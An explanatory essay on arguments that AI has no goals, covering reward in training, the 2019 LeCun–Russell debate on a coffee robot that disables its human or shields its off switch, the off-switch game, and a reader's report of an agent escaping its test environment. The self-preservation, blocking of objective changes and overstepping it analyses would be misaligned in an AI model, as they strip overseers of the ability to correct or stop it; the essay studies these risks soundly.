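# Why people dismiss AI risk: beliefs about whether AI has goals, and why they resist correction

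## What it means to say that AI has no goals

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. Many people doubt such warnings. Some expect progress to stall, or trust engineers to fix problems as they arise. Others think the warnings rest on a misunderstanding of machines. In their view, an AI system has no goals and cannot be motivated by reward, so it has no reason to harm anyone.

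In a June 2023 manifesto, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals, it doesn't want to kill you" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He argued that AI is not alive and will not come alive any more than a toaster will. Yet in the same essay, according to AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023), he called AI medical chatbots "already more empathetic than their human counterparts". He presumably meant that the chatbots do what an empathetic doctor does, not that they feel for the patient. The words "goal" and "want" can likewise describe either what a system feels or how it behaves, and much of the disagreement depends on which sense is meant.

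### The everyday argument

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the everyday argument looks like this:

1. AI feels no pleasure, so reward means nothing to it.
2. What feels nothing wants nothing.
3. What wants nothing will not act against people.
4. So the warnings about AI are mistaken.

People often also argue that AI does only what it is programmed to do, that someone can always switch it off, and that it is not capable enough yet to be dangerous. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) includes versions of all these in its collection of more than thirty objections to AI risk. Yampolskiy is a computer scientist who believes the risk is serious and likens some doubters to people who deny climate change, so his catalogue is more useful as a history of the objections than as a judgement on them. It shows how old some of them are. Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical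 computer designed in the nineteenth century, could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Alan Turing was already answering an argument from consciousness in his classic paper on machine thinking.

The added reasons can support the conclusion without the numbered premises. For example, if people could reliably switch off any AI system, its goals would matter much less.

As for the numbered premises, they lead to the conclusion only if "wants" means the same thing each time it occurs.

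### Goals and felt wants

A goal in the functional sense is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards, whether or not the system feels anything. A felt want is a desire that someone experiences, along with pleasure or frustration. A thermostat steers a room towards a set temperature, and a chess program steers towards checkmate, finding another route if its opponent blocks one. We don't need to suppose that either one cares about the result. A person steers towards many outcomes and also cares how they turn out.

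In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) described a method of prediction that he called the intentional stance. The observer treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to desire given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. This works on people nearly all the time. It also works on a chess computer, which won't take a knight if doing so would lose a rook a few moves later. Dennett held that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs and desires.

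Dennett himself raised the obvious objection that everything would then have goals. One could say, for example, that the lectern in his lecture room wants to stay where it is. He answered that this description doesn't help anyone predict what the lectern will do, since everybody already knew it would stay put. The thermostat is a borderline case. The same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if attached to other equipment, so very little about it is specific to heat. Dennett then imagined giving it an eye that can spot shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition ties its inner states more closely to the warmth of that particular room, so it becomes more reasonable to say that it has beliefs and desires.

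A reply to him, *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, offers a stricter test. Something has a goal only if the goal unites behaviours that no single underlying mechanism explains. An animal, for example, looks for food in many ways and in response to many sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers all of those behaviours and no others. A thermostat seems to fail this test, because one simple mechanism accounts for everything it does. A chess program has a better claim to having goals, though only within the game.

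A system can have goals in the functional sense even if a complete mechanical account of it is true. Dennett's imaginary Martians are a good reply to people who object that software is "just code" or "just statistics", and so cannot have goals of any kind. The Martians are such capable physicists that they can predict every finger movement of a stockbroker placing an order, without ever thinking of him as wanting anything. But they miss something real if they don't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

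None of this means that the chess program feels desire. Even in humans, according to the philosopher Peter Carruthers in *Pleasure and Desire*, affective desires, which involve pleasure and displeasure, are distinct from goal states, though many philosophers confuse the two.

Philosophers disagree about whether wanting requires feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to act in whatever ways one believes will bring it about. On this theory, pleasure often accompanies desire but is not part of its definition. A doubter can still object that the definition applies to organisms with beliefs, and that a language model is not an organism and may not have beliefs.

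On a rival theory, desires are dispositions to feel pleasure and displeasure. Galen Strawson, who defends this theory, argues that desire requires consciousness, and that creatures able to feel but unable to act would still seem to have desires. Timothy Schroeder identifies desire with a kind of reward-based learning, so on his view a creature could have desires without being able to move or feel. Many people will find this outlandish, according to the encyclopedia. The claim that a machine without feelings has no desires is therefore a respectable but disputed philosophical position.

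### How training works and what reward does

A language model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes the usual stages of training. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that these predictions fit a very large body of text. Developers then train the model on examples of instructions paired with good responses. Many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model using people's preferences between answers. These later stages change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a separate filter to a neutral model.

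Reward enters during reinforcement learning. It is a number that scores a system's output, and the algorithm uses it to adjust the system. The grader is the automated process that assigns the number. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the loop: the model writes answers to a batch of prompts, a separate reward model scores them, and the algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With θ for the weights, α for the learning rate (the size of the step) and J for the average reward that the model can expect, the rule is:

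θ ← θ + α∇J(θ)

The symbol ∇J stands for the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises J fastest.

A toy model has a single weight θ and outputs one of two answers, A or B. It outputs A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so at θ = 0 each answer has probability 0.5. A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0.

- The expected reward is J = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.
- The gradient of J is p(1 − p) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
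- With a learning rate of 1, θ goes from 0 to 0.25.
- The new probability of A is 1/(1 + e^(−0.25)), or about 0.56.

A second step brings it to about 0.62, and after ten steps it is about 0.87.

A real training run has to estimate the gradient from sampled answers. In the toy model, a sample of A contributes its reward of 1 times 0.5, the slope of the logarithm of A's probability. A sample of B contributes nothing, because its reward is 0. The two are equally likely, so the average is again 0.25. Many algorithms make this estimate less noisy by first subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward. With a baseline of 0.5, A's reward becomes 0.5 and B's becomes -0.5. A sample of either answer then moves θ by 0.25 in favour of A, so the average step is still 0.25.

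This procedure is arithmetic that a person could do by hand, given enough time, and it changes what the model does whether or not the model feels anything. So the claim that "AI cannot be moved by reward" is false if it means that reward cannot change a system that feels no pleasure.

The procedure also does not show that the model wants reward. The model does not see the number 1 when it chooses A; the algorithm uses that number afterwards to change the weight. The blog post *Models Don't "Get Reward"* compares two ways of teaching dogs to sit. In the familiar one, a dog sits because it likes biscuits. In the other, a trainer asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills the rest. Eventually there are dogs that sit on command, though none has ever had a biscuit. On this view, ordinary reinforcement learning is closer to the breeding. A reader comments that a designer could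 feed the reward to the model as an input, though common methods do not. Some trained models may still come to act on beliefs about what the grader rewards, which is a question for experiments.

The same post discusses an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with a video game called CoinRun. They trained an agent by rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still went right. "Go to the coin" and "go right" had both earned full reward during training, so the reward could not favour one over the other. The researchers chose the reward and the levels, but nobody programmed the agent to ignore coins.

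### Which premises are true

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has long used the example of a heat-seeking missile to answer the claim that machines cannot have goals. In *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, the institute points out that a person chased by such a missile would not be comforted by the thought that it has no sense of purpose. The everyday argument fails because a machine can pursue a target without having a sense of purpose.

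| Premise | If "wants" means felt wants | If "wants" means functional goals |
|---|---|---|
| What feels nothing wants nothing | True by definition | False: a chess program may feel nothing and still steer towards checkmate |
| What wants nothing will not act against people | False: a missile needs no feelings to chase someone | Closer to true, though accidents and human misuse remain |

Neither the felt sense of "wants" nor the functional sense makes both premises true. The argument seems sound only when a reader uses the felt sense in one premise and the functional sense in the next.

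Researchers disagree about the premise that AI feels no pleasure. Lin holds that current language models have no phenomenal consciousness, meaning there is nothing it is like to be one. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) treats the question as unsettled and suggests that researchers would make more progress by asking whether a system has states that are good or bad for it. Someone who is sure that AI feels nothing may be right, but the research doesn't justify that certainty.

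The Future of Life Institute considers consciousness irrelevant to the risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly attributes the danger to what a system can do, since an unconscious system could still detect when people are monitoring it and behave differently when they are not.

*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) disagrees in part, and supports the everyday intuition better than the toaster comparison does. It argues that an AI with good reason to believe itself non-conscious would have less reason to put itself first or to care about being shut down, and could not conclude that its own happiness morally outweighs humanity's survival. This argument applies only if there is a proof of non-consciousness and the AI's conduct follows from that kind of reflection. The chess program protects its king, but not because it values its own experience. The paper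 also grants that problems of alignment (getting a system to pursue what people intend) and misuse would remain.

The supporting premise that AI "does only what it is programmed to do" is false as stated. Engineers write the training algorithm and choose the data and the reward, but they do not write the resulting behaviour line by line. Whether people could switch off a capable system depends partly on whether its goals would lead it to interfere, a question at the centre of a public dispute among researchers in 2019. The premise that AI "is not capable yet" is about particular systems at a particular date, not about whether they want anything, so a person could accept everything above about goals and still believe it.

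The everyday argument fails, but the warnings could still be wrong. A system can have a functional goal without being dangerous, as chess programs do. To escape human control, an AI system would also need great capability and goals that conflict with human interests, and the people overseeing it would have to fail to stop it. Well-informed people doubt each of these.

### Decisive premises and resistance to correction

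Suppose two people both say they are not worried about AI because it has no goals. Both then read about CoinRun and accept that a trained system can steer towards an outcome nobody chose. One starts to worry. The other answers that engineers can still shut the system down. The belief that AI has no goals was a decisive premise only for the first person, whose conclusion changed without it.

People resist correction in two ways. They may keep a belief despite contrary evidence, or, like the second person, change the belief but keep the conclusion they drew from it. Neither is necessarily irrational, because the evidence may be weak or the person may have other good reasons for their view.

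To test whether a premise is decisive, a researcher would have to change belief in it, and as little else as possible, in a randomly chosen group, then compare that group with a control group on both the premise and the conclusion. If the premise is decisive, belief in both should change together. A survey correlation is much weaker evidence, because people who already find the warnings silly may adopt "AI has no goals" as a convenient way to express that. Asking "would you worry if AI did have goals?" is easy and worth doing, but people can misjudge what would change their minds.

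Researchers can conclude that a belief resisted evidence only if they have confirmed that participants read and understood the evidence, and those participants still answered no differently from the control group. The evidence must also address what participants mean by "goal". Someone who thinks of a goal as a felt desire has no reason to change their answer after reading about CoinRun, so it would be a mistake to count that person as stubborn.

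In the other form, the belief shifts relative to the control group but the conclusion does not. Researchers can investigate why participants still hold the conclusion by asking for their reasons before and after the correction. If a participant mentioned the off switch at the start, it was probably one of their reasons all along. A participant who mentions it only after giving up the belief about goals may have gone looking for a replacement.

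## The 2019 dispute over machines without evolved drives

Researchers were already arguing in 1960 about whether a machine could do things its maker didn't intend. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) disputed a belief he attributed to "the man in the street", that a machine produces only what people put into it, so people can always step in and change what it does.

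His best evidence was a program that learned to play checkers. It adjusted how much weight it gave to features of a position by comparing won games with lost ones, and after 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat the man who had programmed it. The programmer could not foresee its tactics, even though he had chosen the features.

Several of Wiener's examples of danger don't depend on the machine wanting power. A factory owner who sets a bottle plant to maximum output may go bankrupt from unsold stock before he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier. A military machine that learns from war games with the wrong scoring rules could win on points while destroying the country that built it. By the time people understood what such a machine was doing, it might be too late to turn it off.

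Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program at IBM, replied in *Science* that September. In the part reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that its apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer specified. He thought the only alternatives were to believe in magic or to believe that human will is an illusion. He overlooked the functional sense of "goal", which requires neither. But his "subsidiary intentions" could include goals that nobody requested. A robot asked for coffee, for example, might guard its off switch as a result.

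Samuel did admit one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain, which he thought might act independently of people (Burck, 1964, *Will the computer outwit man?*). He considered building one about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. The Perceptron, an early neural network whose connections grew stronger when it responded successfully, was a step toward such a machine. Today's language models are also neural networks, so in this respect they are closer to Samuel's exception than to his checkers program.

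In comments on one of Wiener's older papers, Samuel (1981) acknowledged that computers had become far more powerful than Wiener expected, but still called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified". He agreed with Wiener's earlier opinion that the danger lay in human stupidity rather than in any independent will in the machine. The researchers in the 2019 dispute also ended up arguing about human stupidity.

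### The argument from evolution

In September 2019 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador gave a biological version of Samuel's argument in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. On their account, intelligence helps a creature reach its goals but doesn't supply them. Natural selection gave animals the goal of survival by hardwiring it as an instinct. Intelligence also helped our primate ancestors dominate one another, so people tend to assume that intelligence and the drive to dominate go together. LeCun and Zador argued that AI systems have no survival instinct because they never went through natural selection, and that their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

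This is a better argument than the everyday one because the claim is only that AI lacks a particular set of goals that evolution gave to animals, not that AI has no goals.

LeCun and Zador supported their argument with examples of intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, and female orangutans don't seek dominance. Males of both species fight over mates, which suggested to the authors that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. The examples are good evidence that an intelligent creature need not have an urge to dominate, but poor evidence that evolution is the only source of dangerous behaviour, since a machine might resist people for reasons unrelated to mates or status.

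The authors did expect harm from AI, including new weapons and lost jobs. They also briefly mentioned a safeguard, the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being.

### Why a coffee robot would protect its off switch

LeCun shared the article on Facebook, where other researchers joined the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. A commenter, Elliot Olds, began by objecting that power and survival are useful for almost any goal. An AI system trying to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown, because it makes no money while off.

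Survival is an instrumental goal in this example, meaning something a system pursues because it helps achieve another goal. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that very different final goals lead to many of the same instrumental ones.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, then described a robot in a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which each action an agent chooses has certain probabilities of leading to various states and rewards. The robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best policy for getting the coffee includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that he had not given the robot any hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

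Suppose that fetching the coffee is worth 1, and that there is a 0.1 probability that the human will switch the robot off first.

- If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.
- If it disables the human, it gets the coffee for certain but pays a cost c in time or effort, so its reward is 1 − c.
- Disabling the human scores higher when 1 − c > 0.9, which means whenever c is below 0.1.

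More generally, if the task is worth V, the probability of shutdown is p, and disabling the human reduces the machine's reward by c, a pure reward-maximiser disables the human whenever c < pV. Pressing Russell's button doesn't reduce its reward, so it presses the button if the probability of shutdown is above zero.

Survival has no value of its own in this calculation. The robot would have the same reason to intervene if the human were equally likely to unplug the coffee machine instead.

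Russell's example refutes one step of the evolutionary argument by showing that a system with no survival instinct can still have a reason to protect itself. It does not show that any real machine will do so, because it assumes a system that maximises a fixed reward, understands what an off switch does and has a way to stop the person who might use it. Whether trained AI systems are anything like this is largely an empirical question.

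### LeCun's safeguards

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, asked LeCun to respond. LeCun said that he understood the argument, but that it applied only to a fantasy world where engineers could build a superintelligent machine and yet were foolish enough to give it "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He gave five replies.

His first was that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to preserve itself. This is correct for a single errand, because V falls to zero. It is less reassuring if the robot's job is to bring coffee every morning. With 1,000 mornings left and a 0.1 probability of a shutdown that would make the robot miss them all, the threshold for c rises from 0.1 to 100.

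LeCun's most important reply, his second, was that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave safeguard terms out of an open-ended objective. In the coffee example, a safeguard can be a penalty k for disabling a human, which lowers the reward for doing so to 1 − c − k. The behaviour disappears once c + k exceeds 0.1.

| Situation, with c = 0.02 and p = 0.1 | Leave the human alone | Disable the human | Higher score |
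|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee worth 1, no penalty | 0.90 | 0.98 | Disable |
| Coffee worth 1, k = 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.93 | Disable |
| Coffee worth 1, k = 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.88 | Leave alone |
| Task worth 10, k = 0.10 | 9.00 | 9.88 | Disable |

So LeCun was right that a simple term in the objective can remove the behaviour. But the last row shows that a penalty large enough for one task may be too small for another. A designer could avoid that problem by making k enormous, but would still have to correctly specify what the penalty applies to.

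Third, LeCun said that competent designers would include a way to add new terms to the objective when a machine behaved badly in some unforeseen way, as people already do for one another through education and laws. The reasoning in the coffee example poses a problem for this proposal too. A robot that maximises its current objective can expect to score worse on that objective if someone replaces it with a new one, so the robot has the same kind of reason to block the change as to block the off switch. The update mechanism works only if the robot can't interfere with it, or has no reason to.

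LeCun's last two replies were about what people could do if the safeguards failed. He argued first that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent human. He then argued that a second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines "always beat general ones". He gave no evidence for that generalisation, although his second argument depends on it.

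### How the argument moved

Zador raised a different objection to the example. He asked who had decided that switching off the human was the optimal solution. He argued that humans would retaliate or build "protector robots" to stop the coffee robots.

Zador's point is that c may be large. If disabling the human brought a 20 per cent chance of retaliation that stopped the coffee from arriving, the robot's expected reward would be at most 0.8, less than the 0.9 it gets by leaving the human alone. Russell answered that pressing the button was optimal in the specific model he had described. Both were right. Russell had shown what follows if the robot loses little by resisting, and Zador doubted that this condition would hold. But retaliation is a weaker deterrent against a machine that can avoid or survive it, so Zador's objection is less reassuring about more capable systems.

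Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot would have plenty of alternatives to killing people, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody could ever switch off was one of the things researchers were trying to avoid. The forcefield also shows why writing safeguards is hard. Suppose that using it reduces the robot's reward from 1 to 0.97. The forcefield injures nobody, so a penalty for disabling humans doesn't apply. The designer now needs a second penalty, for shielding the switch, and perhaps others for deceiving the person in charge of it or for finishing the job before that person notices.

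LeCun compared Russell's worry to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, and asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" He added that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than hardwired ones, because otherwise non-social animals such as orangutans would try to dominate others more. The animals' behaviour fits this claim but doesn't establish it, because orangutans may have little to gain from dominating others.

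Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, agreed that building an unaligned coffee robot would be easy but asked why anyone would do it. She expected designers to give the robot priorities that put a human life above coffee. She called aligning machines with human values a research challenge, but was more optimistic about it than Russell was. Richard Mallah replied that an objective would need too many caveats for designers to write each one in explicitly, and that companies had strong incentives to sell AI before making it safe enough.

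Russell replied to Rossi that people build unaligned machines "all the time". The standard way of building AI assumes a fixed, known objective, and he gave the example of social media systems that maximise clicks. He saw no hope of working out the right values in advance and putting them into a machine.

LeCun responded that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He thought correction ought to work this way, with engineers changing the objective when problems appear. Russell thought the example proved his point, because capable people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of users. He considered it fortunate that they had been able to reset it.

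The Facebook case supports Russell's point that intelligent designers choose bad objectives and LeCun's point that they can replace those objectives. It doesn't show whether people would manage to replace a bad objective if the system could resist, or if the first serious failure were irreversible.

LeCun also claimed that a threat to humanity's existence would have to be explicitly designed as one. Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, since fossil-fuel companies pursued profit and nobody created them to endanger humanity. LeCun considered this a problem of law and economics that was not specific to AI. He expected machines to be easier to govern than companies, because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly.

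Bengio concluded that the dispute was about whether people could handle misaligned values, and he thought the answer was uncertain. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of fixing the problem, while Russell was not. Neither LeCun nor Zador had given such a figure. A 0.1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, so people could agree about the odds and still disagree about what to do.

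Bengio also warned that even if safeguards exist, a single careless or power-hungry person might release a system without them. As systems become more powerful, their mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react.

### A robot that is unsure what people want

Russell proposed making the machine uncertain about its objective instead of assigning a penalty to every bad action. He had helped develop this idea in *The Off-Switch Game*, with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016). The paper models a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while the human decides whether to stop it.

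Suppose the robot assigns a 0.9 probability to coffee helping the human, which is worth 1, and a 0.1 probability to it harming her, which is worth −2.

- Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7.
- Switching itself off has a value of 0.
- If the human knows whether coffee is good for her, she will allow it when it helps and stop it when it harms, so proposing and waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

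The robot does best by leaving the switch alone. The probability of shutdown is 0.1, as in Russell's coffee example, but there the human's decision was unrelated to whether the coffee was a good idea, so the robot could only gain by avoiding shutdown. In the off-switch game, the human presses the switch exactly when the robot is about to do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot in this game never has an incentive to disable the switch if the human is rational. If the robot is also unsure whether its action is good or bad, it has a positive incentive to leave the switch working.

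The result is less secure when people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, the value of waiting falls to 0.9 − 1.1e. Once e exceeds about 0.18, this is less than 0.7, the value of going ahead without permission, so the robot does better by not waiting. A robot that is certain about what the human wants would bypass her if she made any mistakes.

The robot is sometimes right to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot with too much uncertainty will defer to people but be too inefficient to be useful. Russell's remedy is therefore also demanding for designers. They no longer have to foresee every bad action, but they do have to give the machine a suitable degree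 of uncertainty and an accurate idea of how reliable people are.

### Which premise was decisive

The article argued that AI has no evolved drive to dominate, but by the end of the thread LeCun was mainly arguing that nobody would be foolish enough to leave out safeguards. He thought he and Russell might agree that people can't predict every consequence of a set of incentives, so objectives must be open to change, and that people must change them when bad effects appear. He thought they perhaps disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with an objective that was badly designed and impossible to modify.

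Even when LeCun discussed machines that acquire a self-preservation goal without any evolved instinct, he did not expect a catastrophe, so the absence of evolved drives was probably not decisive for him. He relied more on designers being able to anticipate dangerous behaviour and correct whatever they missed. Zador relied partly on the same premise and partly on his expectation that fighting humans would be too risky for a machine.

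The safeguards may always have been among LeCun's reasons for not worrying. He said that he had understood instrumental goals all along, and the article had already mentioned Asimov's law, so it would be unfair to call this a retreat to a new excuse. He also kept part of the argument about drives, since he continued to describe instrumental goals as weak. But for readers who saw only the article, Russell's example should have mattered a great deal if the absence of a survival instinct was their only reason for not worrying.

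LeCun also argued that the debate was premature because essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous. He said that engineers trained systems in advance, and the systems then carried out their tasks with no regard to the objective. Until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for an intelligent autonomous machine, he said, the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels".

The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) included a comparison from Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who noted that robots still struggled with doorknobs. They compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about traffic accidents in the fourteenth century, when better hygiene would have done far more good. Their argument about priorities was reasonable in 2019, but it holds up poorly now that companies deploy AI agents that work through long tasks with little supervision.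 Russell had replied to LeCun that researchers could see the problem with making a fixed-objective system more capable without knowing how a future system would work.

Neither man has moved far from his 2019 position. In October 2025 Russell signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. LeCun left Meta, and by early 2026 his new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, was working on systems that plan using a model of the world. He still expects engineers to keep such systems under control. In August 2025 he wrote on LinkedIn that they should hardwire AI systems to pursue only the objectives people give them, within guardrails such as submission to humans and empathy. He compared those guardrails to the instincts and drives of animals, so he now wants engineers to give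 machines protective drives that they did not evolve.

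## Whether trained AI systems want anything

In 2019 LeCun could call the argument premature because almost no AI system acted on its own. Researchers can now test parts of the argument by taking a language model from partway through its training, changing what it believes about its reward, and seeing whether its behaviour changes. The case that AI wants nothing has also improved. Its best recent versions start from what developers select for when they build AI, and don't depend on comparing AI to a toaster or on AI lacking consciousness.

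### Drexler's argument from selection

LeCun and Zador had argued that evolution gave animals their drives and that AI did not evolve. Eric Drexler, in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (2025), added an account of what shapes AI instead. Drexler is an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. What a selection process favours determines what kind of thing comes out of it.
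2. Evolution favours whole organisms that survive and reproduce. Every mental capacity in an animal exists because it served that end or came along with something that did.
3. AI developers favour weights that reduce errors on training tasks, designs that learn efficiently, and data that lead to useful behaviour. They don't select a system for its own persistence.
4. So training does not, by default, produce a basic drive to survive or gather resources. It produces "responsive agency", which means that a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role.
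5. Arguments that a capable AI will protect itself assume that it acts on a final goal, and doesn't merely reason about one. Without that assumption they fail.
6. So people can build highly capable AI without building anything that pursues objectives of its own.

Drexler supports the third step by describing how developers work. An animal that dies young passes nothing on, but a training algorithm still uses a failed attempt to adjust the weights. One product may start dozens of models for a brief task and then discard them. Copies of a deployed system can pool what each has learned. Knowledge and skill therefore last without any individual system having to preserve itself.

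The fifth step is a reply to people like Russell. Russell defined his coffee robot as having a final goal, which gave it a reason to guard its off switch. Drexler accepts the reasoning about such a robot but doubts that training normally produces one.

Drexler's title claims more than his argument does. He writes that AI systems can "behave in goal-directed ways", partly because they learn from human writing, which is full of people who want to stay alive and gain power. In a note he lists other routes to self-preserving behaviour, including reinforcement learning and designs that maintain goals over time. He calls this "contingent agency" because it depends on choices developers could make differently. In January 2026 he published a substantially revised version in his newsletter, AI Prospects, under the milder title *The Resource Frame*. It lists claims he is not making, including that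 AI systems cannot show goal-directed behaviour and that AI poses no risks. Drexler therefore denies that survival is the organising principle behind AI's goals, but not that AI has goals in the functional sense.

He also expects a different kind of serious harm. Developers select AI for pleasing people, much as breeders selected dogs, and a system that is very good at giving people what they appear to want could damage their judgement and values. He gives the example of social media algorithms, which successfully maximised engagement but also produced addiction and polarisation.

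The weak point is the move from the third step to the fourth, because selection can produce traits that nobody selected for. The CoinRun agent learned to go right although its designers rewarded it for reaching a coin. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this objection in general terms. It argues that AI developers act like natural selection rather than like engineers, keeping whatever inner structures produce the behaviour they want without knowing what those structures are. If one of those structures is a lasting goal, then by Russell's reasoning survival could be useful to the system even though it was never part of the training objective.

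Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require AI to feel desire. According to *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity that questions their approach, they grant in their book that AI has no desires of its own but hold that people can reason about it as though it did. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance, and its merit depends on how well it predicts what AI systems do.

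In the revised essay, Drexler adds that the burden of proof is on his opponents, who have to show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerously autonomous, while he only has to show that some designs do not. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks catastrophe is inevitable, but not to someone who thinks it is likely enough to worry about, because that person's argument requires only one developer to build the dangerous kind.

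### Boudry's argument from interests

Maarten Boudry, a Belgian philosopher, had been debating three researchers who warned in the journal *PNAS* about AI systems that evolve. He continued the debate on his own site in an essay whose subtitle answers its title: "nothing much". The argument of Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, can be set out as follows:

1. The word "goal" covers two different things. An evolved creature has drives that it cannot bargain away, that stay the same from one context to the next, and that are tied to a sense of self. A digital system has narrow, short-sighted targets that depend on context.
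2. To pursue selfish goals, a thing needs what Boudry calls a "locus of interest", meaning that its own future is at stake in the outcome.
3. Genes have this without being conscious, because successful genes become more common. A deployed language model does not, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.
4. Natural selection in the wild could eventually give AI such interests, but developers are domesticating AI, not releasing it into the wild.
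5. So people who expect AI to seek dominance are attributing the goals of evolved creatures to systems that have only the other kind.

Boudry's argument doesn't depend on consciousness. A moth with deceptive markings on its wings has no idea that it is deceiving anything, but he counts the markings as deception because they benefit the moth's genes. When a language model misleads someone, he sees only the appearance of deception, just as he sees only the appearance of romance when a chatbot declares its love.

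Boudry takes some AI risks seriously and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, since millions of generations of competition might produce the drives that he thinks current systems lack. In *The Selfish Machine*, he and Simon Friederich compare AI development to domestication, because in both cases people decide which individuals get to "reproduce" and choose the cooperative ones. He returned to the comparison in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, published by Human Progress.

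Boudry's definition of deception is reasonable for biologists, but it has little bearing on the harm. A machine's lack of descendants doesn't reduce the harm to the person it misleads. Boudry partly concedes this when he writes that the appearance of deception "can be worrying enough".

The division into two kinds of goal also leaves out targets that a system could have without anyone programming them, that it applies across many situations, and that have nothing to do with survival. Boudry writes that AI systems don't want anything "beyond what has been programmed into them". Taken literally, this repeats the common mistake of thinking that AI does only what it is programmed to do. If he means that everything a model does comes from its training, the claim is true but not very reassuring.

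Boudry adds that if nobody asks a language model anything, it will "sit there impassively until the end of time". This is truer of a chatbot than of an agent that a company has given a long task. One reader replied that agents already pursue goals for an hour or so and that this period is doubling about every seven months. Another said that an agent running on OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. That reader argued that the agent needed no malice to do this, only great competence at the task it was optimising.

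The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about AI, defends talk of AI "drives" because such talk is useful for prediction. Boudry replies that the real issue is whether any single system's goals are coherent enough to make it a unified agent. Researchers can investigate this, at least partly, by checking whether a model pursues the same goal across different tasks.

### What the philosophical review adds

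In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the three objections they consider most popular: that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, that the real danger is human weakness, and that people will have many chances to intervene. The claim that AI has no goals is not among them. The review appeared in *Ethics and Information Technology* only four days after Drexler's essay, so it contains no reply to him.

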